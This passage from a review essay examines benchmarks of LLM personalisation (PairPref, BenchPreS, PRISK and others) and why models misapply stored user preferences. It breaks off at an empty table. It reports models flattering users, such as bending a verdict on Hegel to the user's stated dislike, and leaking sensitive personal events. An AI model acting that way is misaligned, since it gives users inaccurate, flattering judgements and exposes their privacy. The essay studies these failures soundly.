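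The equivalent for Ana would be to infer from her detective story that she is an intellectual sort of reader, and then recommend history podcasts and a tour of museums. The assistant would be relying on how often people who like detective stories also like museums, instead of asking about her reasons.

### Personality as the bridge

*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut with better-studied categories. It sorts preferences by the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In its example, a friend who likes new experiences, finds parties draining and avoids small talk once mentioned a rooftop mixer. If he asks for something to do on Saturday, a program that searches by topic may find that remark and suggest another party. Someone who knows him would suggest something new that he could do alone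 or with a few close friends.

Their dataset has 1,200 pairs of preference and question, split evenly among the high and low ends of five personality traits. For four of the traits, they assume that people want things that match their personality. They assume the opposite for neuroticism, because anxious people want safety. For example, an anxious traveller is expected to choose a three-hour layover, and a calm one a 45-minute layover that gets her home sooner.

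Each question has four options, and the prompt never includes the preference that would settle it. The main results are for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model:

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75% |
| Five preferences from mixed traits | 29.25% |
| Five preferences that share the question's trait | 63% |
| The same five, plus mismatched ones | 61.75% |
| Five that share the trait, each with its trait label | 76% |
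| Trait labels without the preferences | 37.75% |
| Preferences found by an ordinary search tool | 30.25% |
| Preferences found by a search tool trained on traits | 43% |

Trait-matched preferences from other domains helped a great deal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.25% right with them. Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that models can reason from personality well enough and that the bottleneck is retrieving relevant preferences from a mixed, unlabelled history. Ordinary search looks for remarks on the same topic, so it misses useful remarks on other topics. Training the search tool to match traits raised accuracy from about 30% to 43%.

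That is a fair account of the numbers, but a real assistant could not reach 63% this way. To choose five matching preferences, the researchers had to know which trait the question depended on, and they took that from the answer key. If all five preferences show a love of spontaneity and one of the four options is spontaneous, a model can pick that option because it resembles them, without understanding the user's personality.

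The checks on human readers make this more likely. Annotators who were shown the user's actual preference chose the matching option 78% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better without seeing the preference. It may be very good at inferring what users prefer, or the items may contain cues that a model recognises more easily than people do.

The trait labels also show the problem with stereotypes. Labels without the preferences were only a little better than nothing, and results varied widely by trait. Gemma got every question right for users labelled high in openness, and none for users labelled low in extraversion or low in agreeableness. In another task, where it had to name a user's trait from her preferences, it identified every high trait correctly, but its accuracy on the low ones ranged from 0% to 40%. The researchers attribute this to training on human feedback, which they say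 teaches models to avoid unflattering conclusions about people, so a liking for routine doesn't register as low openness. They didn't test this, but the pattern is worrying whatever its cause, because an assistant that sees every user as curious, organised and sociable will generalise badly for anyone who isn't.

### How far real tastes hang together

The main objection to both benchmarks is that their users are fictional, with tastes designed to fit together. GPT-4.1 generated RealPref's generalised preferences by extending the original ones. In the PACIFIC dataset, the question and the matching preferences all come from the same trait. A language model that scores well may simply have the same associations as the one used to write the test. Real people's tastes may not fit together so neatly, and the same person may love tightly plotted detective stories and sprawling, aimless podcasts.

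Most of the links psychologists have measured between personality and taste are weak. One of the stronger ones appears in *The Do Re Mi's of Everyday Life* (2003), in which Peter Rentfrow and Samuel Gosling found a correlation of about 0.4 between openness and a liking for what they called reflective and complex music, such as jazz and classical. Thomas Schäfer and Claudia Mehlhorn later pooled the research on music in *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?* (2017), and most of the correlations they found were close to zero.

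A correlation of 0.4 is useful for describing a population but gives limited help with one person. If openness and a taste for jazz both follow the usual bell curve, the chance that someone with above-average openness also has an above-average liking for jazz is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0.4$, the chance is 63%, against 50% for a coin toss. An assistant that carries a taste across domains has to make two inferences, first from the music to the trait and then from the trait to, say, a holiday. If both correlations are 0.4 and nothing else connects the two tastes, the correlation between them is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and the chance falls to 55%. Several remarks would improve the estimate of the trait, but they wouldn't strengthen the link between the trait and the holiday.

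In *Listening, Watching, and Reading* (2011), Rentfrow, Lewis Goldberg and Ran Zilca studied the entertainment preferences of more than 3,000 people and found five broad groups that cut across music, books, films and television: communal, aesthetic, dark, thrilling and cerebral. Someone who likes thrilling books tends to like thrilling films. This is decent support for recommending a crime podcast to Ana because she likes detective stories, but it doesn't support using those stories to choose her a holiday.

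The annotators in the PACIFIC study also offer some support for its trait labels. The researchers gave 15 people a personality test, then showed each person questions about the trait on which the test had found them most distinctive. Participants approved of the official answer as their own choice 91% of the time. That rate is high, but the group was small, and the questions left out each person's other traits, on which people usually score nearer the middle.

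Despite this objection, low scores on the benchmarks still count against a model, because one that fails to make an inference people find natural is unlikely to do better with people whose tastes are less tidy. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, which used human data at each stage of the personalisation process, gives a reason to distrust high scores. The models had trouble extracting facts about users from human conversations, and their judgements of which facts were relevant differed from people's. People judged the personalised replies no better than generic ones, while LLM judges widely preferred the personalised replies.

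### Shoppers who bought more than books

Testing whether actual tastes carry over requires data on the same people's behaviour in several domains. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses years of Amazon reviews by real shoppers, whose tastes were not scripted to be consistent. It tests whether language models can use a shopper's reviews in some departments to make predictions in another, including how many stars the shopper would give a particular home or kitchen product.

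Without any history, GPT-5's predictions were off by 0.43 stars on average. With the shopper's reviews of electronics, its error fell to 0.30, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 0.9 to 0.55. Reviews of books helped little, and on many measures the results were close to those with no history.

For comparison, GPT-5's error was 0.26 when it could read shoppers' earlier reviews of home and kitchen products. The two experiments may have used different shoppers, but if the figures are roughly comparable, the electronics reviews reduced the error about three-quarters as much as home and kitchen reviews would have.

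Zhang and colleagues suggest that electronics and home goods share features people care about, such as brand, durability and how well they work. A shopper who complains that her headphones broke after a month will probably mind if her toaster does too. In terms of the argument about Ana, the shopper's review contains a reason that also applies to toasters.

Another possible explanation is that some people give five stars to nearly everything, a habit that any set of their reviews would reveal. This can't be the full explanation, because book reviews would reveal the habit too, unless people rate books by a different standard. The star predictions therefore seem to be evidence that tastes carry over between similar domains, but they don't cleanly measure how much.

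Predicting which product a shopper wanted was harder. When GPT-5 ranked several products, its score for the top three places, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 with reviews from the home department and 0.30 with pooled reviews of books, electronics and personal care. Reviews from other departments evidently help more in predicting a shopper's opinion of a product than in predicting which product she wants.

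GPT-5 produced its best rankings from outside the home department when the three departments were pooled. But its error in predicting stars was 0.35, worse than with electronics alone, so the extra reviews seem to have interfered with its predictions. Condensing the history first with a memory program didn't reliably help. Three of the five programs reduced the error, to 0.32 at best, and two increased it, to 0.41 at worst. An assistant with years of notes on a user has the same problem, and summarising the notes won't necessarily solve it.

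The researchers kept only shoppers with long review histories, who may have firmer opinions than most people. The minimum ranged from 50 to 1,000 past reviews, depending on the department. The result for books also applies only to recommending home goods, so it is no reason to ignore Ana's novels when she asks for a podcast.

### The first reaction in the new domain

An assistant needs a guess from another domain only until the user reacts to it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a few examples from the new domain improve on such a guess in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*. They trained models on some topics and tested them on others, such as music, finance and food. The score was the percentage of replies that an automatic evaluator preferred to a reference answer.

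Even with five examples from a new topic, existing personalisation methods scored 11 to 19 points lower on it than on familiar topics. The researchers' own method scored 6 points lower. It keeps a written summary of the user's lasting preferences separate from a representation of how answers in each domain usually look, so that a domain's conventions aren't mistaken for the user's preferences. It also limits how much the model can change when there are only a few examples, and loosens the limit as more arrive.

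In a separate comparison, their method scored 54.7% with no examples from the new topic and 66.9% with one. With three examples, it reached about 90% of its score with ten. So the assistant may learn more from Ana's reaction to one podcast than from studying the novels further. It could offer her one self-contained mystery, mention that it is guessing from her taste in books, and use her response to choose the next.

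However, the evaluator's idea of a good answer calls for some caution. In Wang and colleagues' showcase example, a user asks how to relax after a busy day, and the reply suggests a walk through a historic neighbourhood, then some history reading, then the user's favourite bubble tea. The researchers present this as a success because it combines the user's known interests, but a tired person might have preferred a suggestion unrelated to those interests, such as a bath.

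## Applying a preference where it does not belong

The user who wanted to relax after a busy day did like history and bubble tea, but the assistant's decision to apply both preferences that evening was doubtful.

Applicability is easy to confuse with relevance. Suppose Ana asks for a novel to give her father, who reads naval history. Her love of Japanese detective stories is relevant, because she is asking about novels, but it doesn't apply, because her father will be the one reading. Relevance depends on the preference $p$ and the request $q$. Applicability also depends on the situation $s$, so the same preference and request can give

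$$a(p, q, s_{\text{for herself}}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a(p, q, s_{\text{for her father}}) = 0$$

Software that searches Ana's notes for remarks on the subject of her request will find the detective stories in both cases.

### Forms of over-personalisation

An assistant can misuse a true preference in several ways:

| Form | Ana's request | Over-personalised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beneficiary | A novel for her father | A Japanese detective story |
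| Wrong occasion | A reading for a friend's wedding | A passage from a murder mystery |
| Irrelevance | How to descale a kettle | Instructions that compare limescale to clues |
| Repetition | Five questions on five subjects | Five answers that mention her love of detective stories |
| Narrowing | Ten novels for the summer | Ten short Japanese detective stories |

A grader who knows the situation can spot the first three in a single suggestion. Repetition shows up only across several answers, each of which might be fine by itself. Narrowing is the hardest for Ana to notice, because she would have to know which books the assistant left out.

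### One request in two situations

*PairPref* (September 2026) is the most direct test of whether assistants apply a preference for the wrong person or on the wrong occasion. Each of its 1,227 pairs puts the same preference, request and four candidate replies into two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one.

In one pair, a user who wants mouth-numbingly hot food asks "What should I order?" In the first situation, nobody is sharing the user's bowl. In the second, someone is sharing it and has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The options are a hot pot with extra chillies, a medium-heat hot pot, a mild noodle soup and an irrelevant remark about a pizza delivery. A model passes the pair if it picks the extra chillies when the bowl isn't shared and either of the milder dishes when it is. Random guessing would pass one pair in eight, and always following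 the preference would pass none.

The most common change, in 296 pairs, is to the person who will benefit. Others involve who the user is with, the occasion, the user's physical state or mood, time, money and the role the user is playing. The model always receives the preference in a list with 15 others, so it doesn't have to search for it. The researchers also showed another model only the request and the four replies. They did this three times for each pair and dropped the pair if that model chose the preference-following reply more than once.

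The models then answered the same requests without candidates to choose from. A model passed only if it used the preference in the situation where it applied, left it out in the other, and gave a suitable answer in both.

| Model | Passed, choosing a reply | Passed, writing freely | Used the preference both times, writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
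| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two kinds of pass follow different rules, so the first two columns aren't directly comparable. But the models also had trouble writing answers for pairs they had judged correctly when choosing. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations in 719 of the pairs with usable written answers, but in 641 of those it still used the preference in both answers it wrote.

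One of these pairs concerns a user at a market counter who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. When the user's wristband had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended a pour-over. When the credit covered only the self-serve urn, the model chose the house drip coffee from the four candidates. But when it wrote its own answer in the same situation, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on a pastry and walking 35 to 40 minutes to a better coffee shop.

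*PairPref* counts that answer as a failure, which is debatable. The word "only" makes the preference exclusive, and someone who holds it might well choose a pastry over coffee from an urn. The shared bowl is a much clearer case because another person has to eat the result.

In multiple choice, the prompt that told models to be careful made Claude Opus 5 use the preference less often where it didn't belong (from 11.5% of situations to 3.6%), but also where it did (from 76.4% to 67.6%). The researchers also tried the prompt on five models' written answers. GPT-6 Astra improved the most, passing 26.8% of pairs instead of 17.9%, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both situations slightly more often.

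### When a light touch counts as an error

A reply that recommends mild soup with chilli oil on the side for the shared bowl could fail the test, even though it seems considerate. The grader, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave each written answer 1 if it relied on the preference openly or centrally, 0.5 if it relied on it implicitly, and 0 if it didn't rely on it. The results above count a score of 0.5 as using the preference.

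Light touches can't explain most of the failures, though. Where the preference didn't belong, Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers averaged 0.647 on this scale. At least 18.3% of them must have scored 0, since the model passed that many pairs. If $f$ is the share of answers with full use and $l$ the share with light use, then

$$f + l \le 0.817, \qquad f + 0.5\,l = 0.647, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \ge 2(0.647) - 0.817 \approx 0.48$$

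In at least nearly half of its answers, the model relied openly or centrally on a preference it should have set aside. The same calculation gives minimums of 53% to 74% for the other five models with published averages.

A greater worry is that nobody checked the grader's verdicts on written answers against human verdicts. The researchers also left out pairs that included a hedged answer, such as "order this if you're alone and that if you're sharing". Hedged answers can be useful, but the model already had the details of the situation, so hedging avoids the decision being tested.

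Feng and colleagues' benchmark, RPEval, uses the labels "Ignore", "Support" and "Dominate", so a preference can influence a recommendation without deciding it. When the user wants a restaurant, a liking for spicy food is labeled "Support" and vegetarianism is labeled "Dominate". A habit of eating fast food on weekdays is labeled "Ignore" if the request is about a holiday dinner.

The models had the most trouble with "Ignore". Even when the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied, DeepSeek-V3 correctly labelled 38% of the preferences it should have ignored, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%. People labelled 86% correctly. On "Dominate", GPT-4.1 scored 96%, nearly matching people. When they had to judge several preferences at once, the models labelled all of them correctly 2% to 6% of the time, compared with 73% for people. All four models date from 2025 or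 earlier, but *PairPref* found the same weakness in their successors.

In written replies, RPEval distinguishes filter bubbles from a milder error called "redundant information", in which the reply offers both suggestions that match the preference and general ones, although the user needs only one kind. Both errors were common, while neglect was rare. A judge model also scored the severity of each error from 0 to 5, so a passing mention of the wrong preference can count less than a reply built around it. The agreement between its scores and those of two human annotators was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

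### Jokes in a loan application

Ana's father would read her gift, and other people would likewise read the messages that an assistant writes for her. BenchPreS, by Yoon and colleagues, tests such messages on 39 formal tasks, such as asking a court clerk for special arrangements at a hearing. Each of its ten fictional users has about 150 notes in memory. Five of these notes are preferences about how the assistant writes, covering its role, format, tone, use of markers such as emojis, and what it calls the user. On average, fewer than two of the five suit a given message. For example, a preference for bold type may suit a message to a tax official because it makes the important figures easier to find, but a preference for jokes would not suit it.

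One model opened an application for a personal loan with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", applying a preference that did not suit the message. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applies, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that it applies. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the unsuitable preferences and 89% of the suitable ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. GPT-5.2 did best overall, but it still applied 41% of the unsuitable preferences and 87% of the suitable ones. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so they hadn't overlooked any.

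The comparison across models only weakly supports Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that models which follow preferences better also misapply them more. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.49 across the ten models, but only about 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small, older model that applied few preferences, whether suitable or not. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each applied 87% to 89% of the suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. A model can evidently follow preferences well without misapplying them as often as Gemini 3 Pro does.

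Step-by-step reasoning raised both rates in each of the two models tested with and without it. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison of products from different companies because only one feature of each model changes.

### Fewer options and friendlier verdicts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models for irrelevance, narrowing and flattery. Flattery, usually called sycophancy, here means bending a judgement towards the user's opinion or not telling users when they are at fault. The researchers ran their benchmark, PRISK, with no information about the user, with a profile, with past conversations, and with both.

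These are the averages across the models, with people's ratings of how useful the answers were:

| What the score measures | No user information | Profile and conversations | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 54.0 | 3.1, then 3.6 |
| Share of useful options suggested | 81.3 | 39.6 | 4.6, then 4.3 |
| Resistance to flattery | 86.9 | 25.3 | 3.9, then 3.8 |

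The study reports average degradation of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are the differences in points between the two columns of scores, not the percentage of answers that were bad. For irrelevance, an LLM judge marked each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the marks to 0–100. A fall from 99.9 to 54.0 therefore means the average mark fell from 5 to about 3.2. The judge's instructions describe a 3 as an answer whose use of the profile has "debatable" relevance.

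Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then added an irrelevant comparison to crime statistics. The researchers attached the profile to the question with a "personalization prompt", which a model could reasonably take as a request to use the profile. The falls may therefore be steeper than in a product that keeps its notes about the user in the background.

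To measure narrowing, the researchers asked 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 fictional people and pooled all the suggestions. For each person, a language model then marked which options in the pool would be useful. If $A$ is the set of useful options and $C$ the set that the model suggested, the score is

$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Recall favours long lists. If 13 options would be useful and an assistant picks the best five, its recall is 38%, though many users would prefer the shorter list. A drop in recall is therefore weak evidence of harm, unless it matters which options are missing.

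Users' profiles clearly affected the answers to one question, about ways to earn extra income. The models steered women towards crafts and photography, and people of 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks. People in poor health were less likely to see better-paid options such as consulting. The profiles gave no good reason to withhold most of these options. An illness might make some jobs harder, but consulting from home could suit someone who is unwell better than many of the alternatives.

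The evidence on flattery is clearer because the right answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. A user who preferred pragmatism and found German idealism obscure asked GPT-5.4 to evaluate the philosopher Hegel. The model presented Hegel's obscurity as probably the main point and gave the user's "stated preference" as the reason. When Wang and colleagues reversed users' preferences, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side. The user's dislike of Hegel could reasonably affect which book the assistant recommends, but it isn't evidence of how important Hegel is.

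### Knowing when to hold back

A test with one question at a time can't detect repetition. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, placed their questions within a longer history of each user's activity. They built 200 users from more than a million anonymised interactions on social media, then added invented conversations, calendars and life events. Five of the tasks test restraint. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among eight set-ups, which used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different ways of reading the history:

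| What the assistant must do | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Answer a general question without forcing in a preference | 75%–87% |
| Help without revealing a sensitive event, such as a divorce | 38%–77% |
| Leave out personal details that the user has ruled out or that would be awkward | 60%–83% |
| Vary the posts it recommends after a few on one subject | 60%–85% |
| Stop steering every chat answer back to the same preference | 81%–98% |

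These scores look much better than those from *PairPref*, but the tasks are easier in one respect. An assistant that ignored the user would do well on most of them but fail every pair in *PairPref*. Jiang and colleagues test the use of preferences separately, and in that test the same set-ups scored only 44% to 58% on ordinary personalised chat answers.

The most serious failures involve sensitive events. In the researchers' example, an assistant asked for a hotel should not mention the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of its answers on this task when it had the user's whole history in context, and in 6.5% when it worked from a summary it had written itself.

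Jiang and colleagues use the term "over-personalization tax" for the risk that a model becomes more intrusive as it gets better at using information about the user. This risk differs between models. Switching from the full history to a summary raised Gemini's average score on the first three tasks in the table from about 57% to 70% but lowered GPT-5.5's from about 75% to 71%.

### Who decides, and who would mind

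In most of these benchmarks, someone other than the user decides when a preference should not apply. Ana might want to give her father a detective story to share something she loves. If so, a benchmark would mark the answer she wanted as wrong.

The researchers' main reply is that independent judges usually agree:

- **PairPref.** Two annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements about whether a preference applied.
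- **RPEval.** Annotators initially agreed on about 92% of the items.
- **BenchPreS.** Three annotators were unanimous on 94.3% of the candidate preferences.
- **PRISK.** Six people accepted between 84% and 90% of the automatic judgements, depending on the type of error.

The details make these figures less reassuring. The *PairPref* annotators saw 200 pairs, after the researchers had rewritten situations in 107 of them. Both annotators confirmed the original labels in 90% of the pairs, but they agreed much less about which replies were acceptable, picking exactly the same set only 62% of the time. The BenchPreS annotators were the researchers themselves. In RPEval, annotators who disagreed with the language model's label then read its reasons and could switch to the model's label. The people who checked PRISK reviewed the judge's verdict and explanation, and it is easier to agree with a verdict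 than to reach the same one independently.

The high agreement also comes partly from leaving out hard cases. Yoon and colleagues kept only unanimous labels and removed tasks such as negotiating with a former partner, because the right tone depends on the relationship. The models' failures are harder to excuse because they occurred in cases where people found the answer obvious, but the benchmarks provide little evidence about cases where people disagree. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists.

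Agreement about norms is most convincing when the result affects someone other than the user. For example, a bank can reject a loan application that contains jokes, even if the applicant likes them. In BenchPreS, having preferences in memory lowered the rating of how well Gemini 3 Pro's messages achieved their purpose from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5, while GPT-5.2's rating hardly changed. When only the user is affected, as with the coffee, her own opinion should count for more than an annotator's.

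Users may not mind some of what these tests count as errors. In PRISK, annotators rated answers with more irrelevant personal details as more useful, 3.6 compared with 3.1. But their ratings don't show how the person in the profile would have reacted.

Ratings are a poor measure of how much recommendations have narrowed. Useful-item recall fell by half, while the usefulness rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.3. A woman who asks about extra income and gets a sensible list of crafts may rate it highly because she can't tell from the list that the assistant would have suggested consulting to a man with the same skills.

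## Why assistants over-apply preferences

If Ana likes Japanese detective stories and asks her assistant for a novel for her father, it might make the same recommendation, a Japanese detective story, for any of three reasons. The assistant may not recognise that her taste doesn't apply to a present for someone else. It may recognise this but decide to use her taste anyway. Or it may decide not to use her taste but still recommend a detective story.

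### Knowing, deciding and writing

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) measured the three steps separately. They took 3,557 preferences from BenchPreS and RPEval and reduced the labels to "Apply" and "Suppress". Four open models either labelled the preferences without answering the request or answered without labelling. GPT-5.4 then graded each answer from 1 to 10 for leakage (how strongly it reflected the preferences it should have left out) and for fulfilment (how well it reflected the ones it should have used).

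On BenchPreS, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the inapplicable preferences, but its answers still scored 9.44 out of 10 for leakage, which measures how much they reflected those preferences. The other three models labelled 79% to 91% correctly and had leakage scores between 9.04 and 9.51. The models used these preferences even though the prompt for the answers told them to consider which preferences were relevant.

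Models don't always judge applicability this well. On RPEval, Gemma labelled only 74% of the inapplicable preferences correctly, and the models that Feng and colleagues originally tested on that benchmark did far worse. Those were different models, though, and they chose from three labels. A model may choose a middle label such as "Support" when it would have chosen "Suppress" if it had only two options.

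Jang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity still distinguished applicable from inapplicable preferences when its task was to write an answer. They used probes like those used on the flight-booking models, training them on the model's activity while it was labelling preferences and testing them on its activity in the answer-writing task. In the middle and later layers, the probes scored 0.8 to 1.0, where 0.5 is chance.

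This is good evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence that the model understands the situation. Every BenchPreS task is formal, so a probe could do well by learning that playful preferences are usually unsuitable. The researchers made sure that no identical preference appeared in both the training and test sets, but two differently worded requests for jokes could still be split between them. They also found that high probe confidence didn't reliably predict correct behaviour by the model.

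To separate errors in deciding which preferences apply from errors in writing the answer, the researchers asked the models to label each preference and then answer in the same reply. An error counted as a decision error if the answer followed a wrong label, and as a writing error if the answer contradicted a correct one. Decision errors were more common than writing errors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models also labelled preferences less accurately than when labelling was their only task. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on the inapplicable BenchPreS preferences fell from 84% to 19%.

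Jang and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs when the model decides whether a preference applies. For Gemma on BenchPreS, this explains only part of the problem. When Gemma had to label preferences as applicable or not before answering, it labeled 90% of the inapplicable ones correctly, and its leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83. Its wrong labels therefore can't account for most of the leakage in its ordinary answers. Gemma may decide much less accurately when it doesn't have to write labels, or it may make no separate decision at all. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it shows Gemma's decisions only when Gemma has to write them down.

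### Sensitivity and bias

The models' labels could have become worse through lower sensitivity or a change in bias, two terms from signal detection theory. Psychologists use the theory to study judgements such as whether a faint tone has sounded. A listener's sensitivity is how well she can tell trials with a tone from trials without one. Her bias is how readily she answers "yes". If someone pays her for every tone she catches, she will say "yes" more often, so she will catch more tones but also report more that never sounded, even though her sensitivity has not changed.

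With people, researchers have to infer the strength of the impression from the answers. With an open language model, they can read it from the probabilities the model gives to the two labels:

$$s = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress})$$

If the model gives "Apply" a probability of 0.8 and "Suppress" 0.2, the score is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. A score of 0 means the two labels are equally likely, so a model that picks the more likely label applies every preference with a score above 0.

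Here are invented scores for ten preferences, before and after a shift of 1.5 towards "Apply":

| | Original scores | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Five preferences that apply | 3.0, 2.2, 1.5, 0.8, −0.3 | 4.5, 3.7, 3.0, 2.3, 1.2 |
| Five that don't apply | 0.4, −0.6, −1.2, −1.9, −2.7 | 1.9, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4, −1.2 |
| Rightly used | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Wrongly used | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |

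Sensitivity here is the chance that a randomly chosen applicable preference has a higher score than a randomly chosen inapplicable one. There are 25 such pairs, and the applicable preference scores higher in 24 of them. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so sensitivity stays the same even though misuse triples. If sensitivity fell, the two groups of scores would overlap more, and the model would tend to miss more of the preferences it should use as well as misuse more of the others.

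### The effect of announcing an answer

Jang and colleagues measured these scores under three prompts. They asked the model for the labels alone, for the labels followed by the fixed phrase "Task completed.", or for the labels followed by a personalised answer. They read the scores while the model was labelling and never let it write the answer, so the answer task could affect the labels only by being mentioned in the prompt.

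If $\mu_A$ is the average score of the applicable preferences and $\mu_S$ the average score of the others, the shift in bias between the answer prompt and the labels-only prompt is

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A^{\text{answer}} - \mu_A^{\text{labels}}) + (\mu_S^{\text{answer}} - \mu_S^{\text{labels}})\right]$$

This shift was positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.30 for Gemma on RPEval to 5.17 for Gemma on BenchPreS. Because the score is a logarithm, a shift of 0.30 multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 1.35, and a shift of 5.17 by about 175. The fixed phrase produced shifts between −1.07 and 0.19, so adding just any second step to the prompt wasn't enough to cause the bias. The bias also didn't come from early mistakes in a list of labels influencing later ones, because the researchers had filled in the correct labels for the earlier preferences.

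With Ministral-3-14B, the full announcement of an answer produced an average shift of 1.51. A shorter announcement without the words "Apply" and "Suppress" still produced an average shift of 0.89. When the second step was arithmetic, the average shift was 0.47. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model having any real work to do next.

Sensitivity changed by less than the researchers' margin for noise in 11 of the 12 combinations. But it fell slightly in nine of them, and some of the margins were wide, so a small loss is still possible. The shift in bias is much clearer than any change in sensitivity.

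Giving the models more time to think did not reduce leakage. GPT-OSS-20B's leakage on BenchPreS was 8.04 with a low reasoning budget, 8.16 with a medium budget and 8.06 with a high one. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning made models apply more preferences of both kinds. A model may use the extra reasoning to work out how to satisfy a preference, as Claude Opus 5 seemed to do when it sent the coffee drinker to another shop.

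Reasoning appears to help when a model is told to use suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones. When Yoon and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model this instruction, the version with reasoning misapplied fewer preferences than the version without it and used more of the suitable ones.

If bias causes the wrong labels, removing it should correct them. Jang and colleagues estimated the bias for each model and dataset on a fifth of the items, then subtracted it from every score before the model chose its labels. On BenchPreS, Ministral-3-8B then labelled 71% of inapplicable preferences correctly, up from 15%.

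The correction improved the labels more than the answers. On the RPEval items that state preferences outright, the same model's wrong labels for inapplicable preferences fell from 45% to 30%, but its leakage fell only from 5.37 to 4.94. For Gemma, whose shift on these items was small, the correction changed nothing. Some of the remaining leakage may be coincidence, since a popular suggestion can match a preference the model has never seen. In *PairPref*, answers written without stored preferences still agreed slightly with the omitted ones.

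These experiments covered only fairly small open models (8 to 31 billion parameters), so the leading commercial models may not have the same bias. *PairPref* found a similar gap between choosing and writing in larger models, but its results don't show which step failed. *PairPref* also tested a classifier that only judged whether the preference applied to a situation and didn't write an answer. It judged that the preference applied in 87.9% of the situations where it did and 25.2% of those where it didn't, which was much more selective than writing freely.

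### Too many memories and too much attention

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the problem to how assistants fetch and read their notes. The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users and tests for irrelevance, repetition and flattery. In one question, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages.

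Adding a memory system lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with a simple search of past conversations and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises them. A model without notes about the user has little to misuse, so its high score is expected. The difference between the two memory systems is more informative because it suggests that richer notes can make misuse worse.

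Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems fetched notes even for unrelated questions, when they should have fetched nothing. The models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call attraction bias. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, words from irrelevant preferences, such as "lively" and "reunion", became more probable in the reply, and the suggestions shifted towards a party. They suspect that stronger models are more prone to this because they attend more closely to their context. Their results are mixed, since the smallest model was the worst at ignoring a single irrelevant preference, but GPT-5 was the worst at ignoring several.

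Over-eager retrieval is a convincing explanation for the cooking example, because a model can't misuse a note it never receives. It is less convincing for Ana's gift to her father, because even a good search would retrieve her taste in novels. *PairPref* tested this explanation by cutting the list of stored preferences from 16 to five while keeping the one being tested. Misuse on multiple-choice questions rose slightly in four of the five models and fell in the fifth, GPT-6 Astra, from 14.7% to 11.7%.

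Heavy attention to memory may help cause the bias that Jang and colleagues measured. Their models received the same preferences under every prompt, so retrieval can't explain the shift, but announcing an answer might make a model attend more to its notes. Neither study tested this. *PairPref* notes that attention weights alone don't establish a cause. Researchers would have to change the attention and see whether misuse fell.

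A general tendency to use preferences can't fully explain over-application either, because models also neglect preferences. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) found that the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

### What the remedies cost

A remedy for misuse should also preserve useful personalisation, so the table compares misuse and wanted use before and after each remedy. Figures are comparable only within a row because the tests and scales differ.

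| Remedy | Misuse | Wanted use |
|---|---|---|
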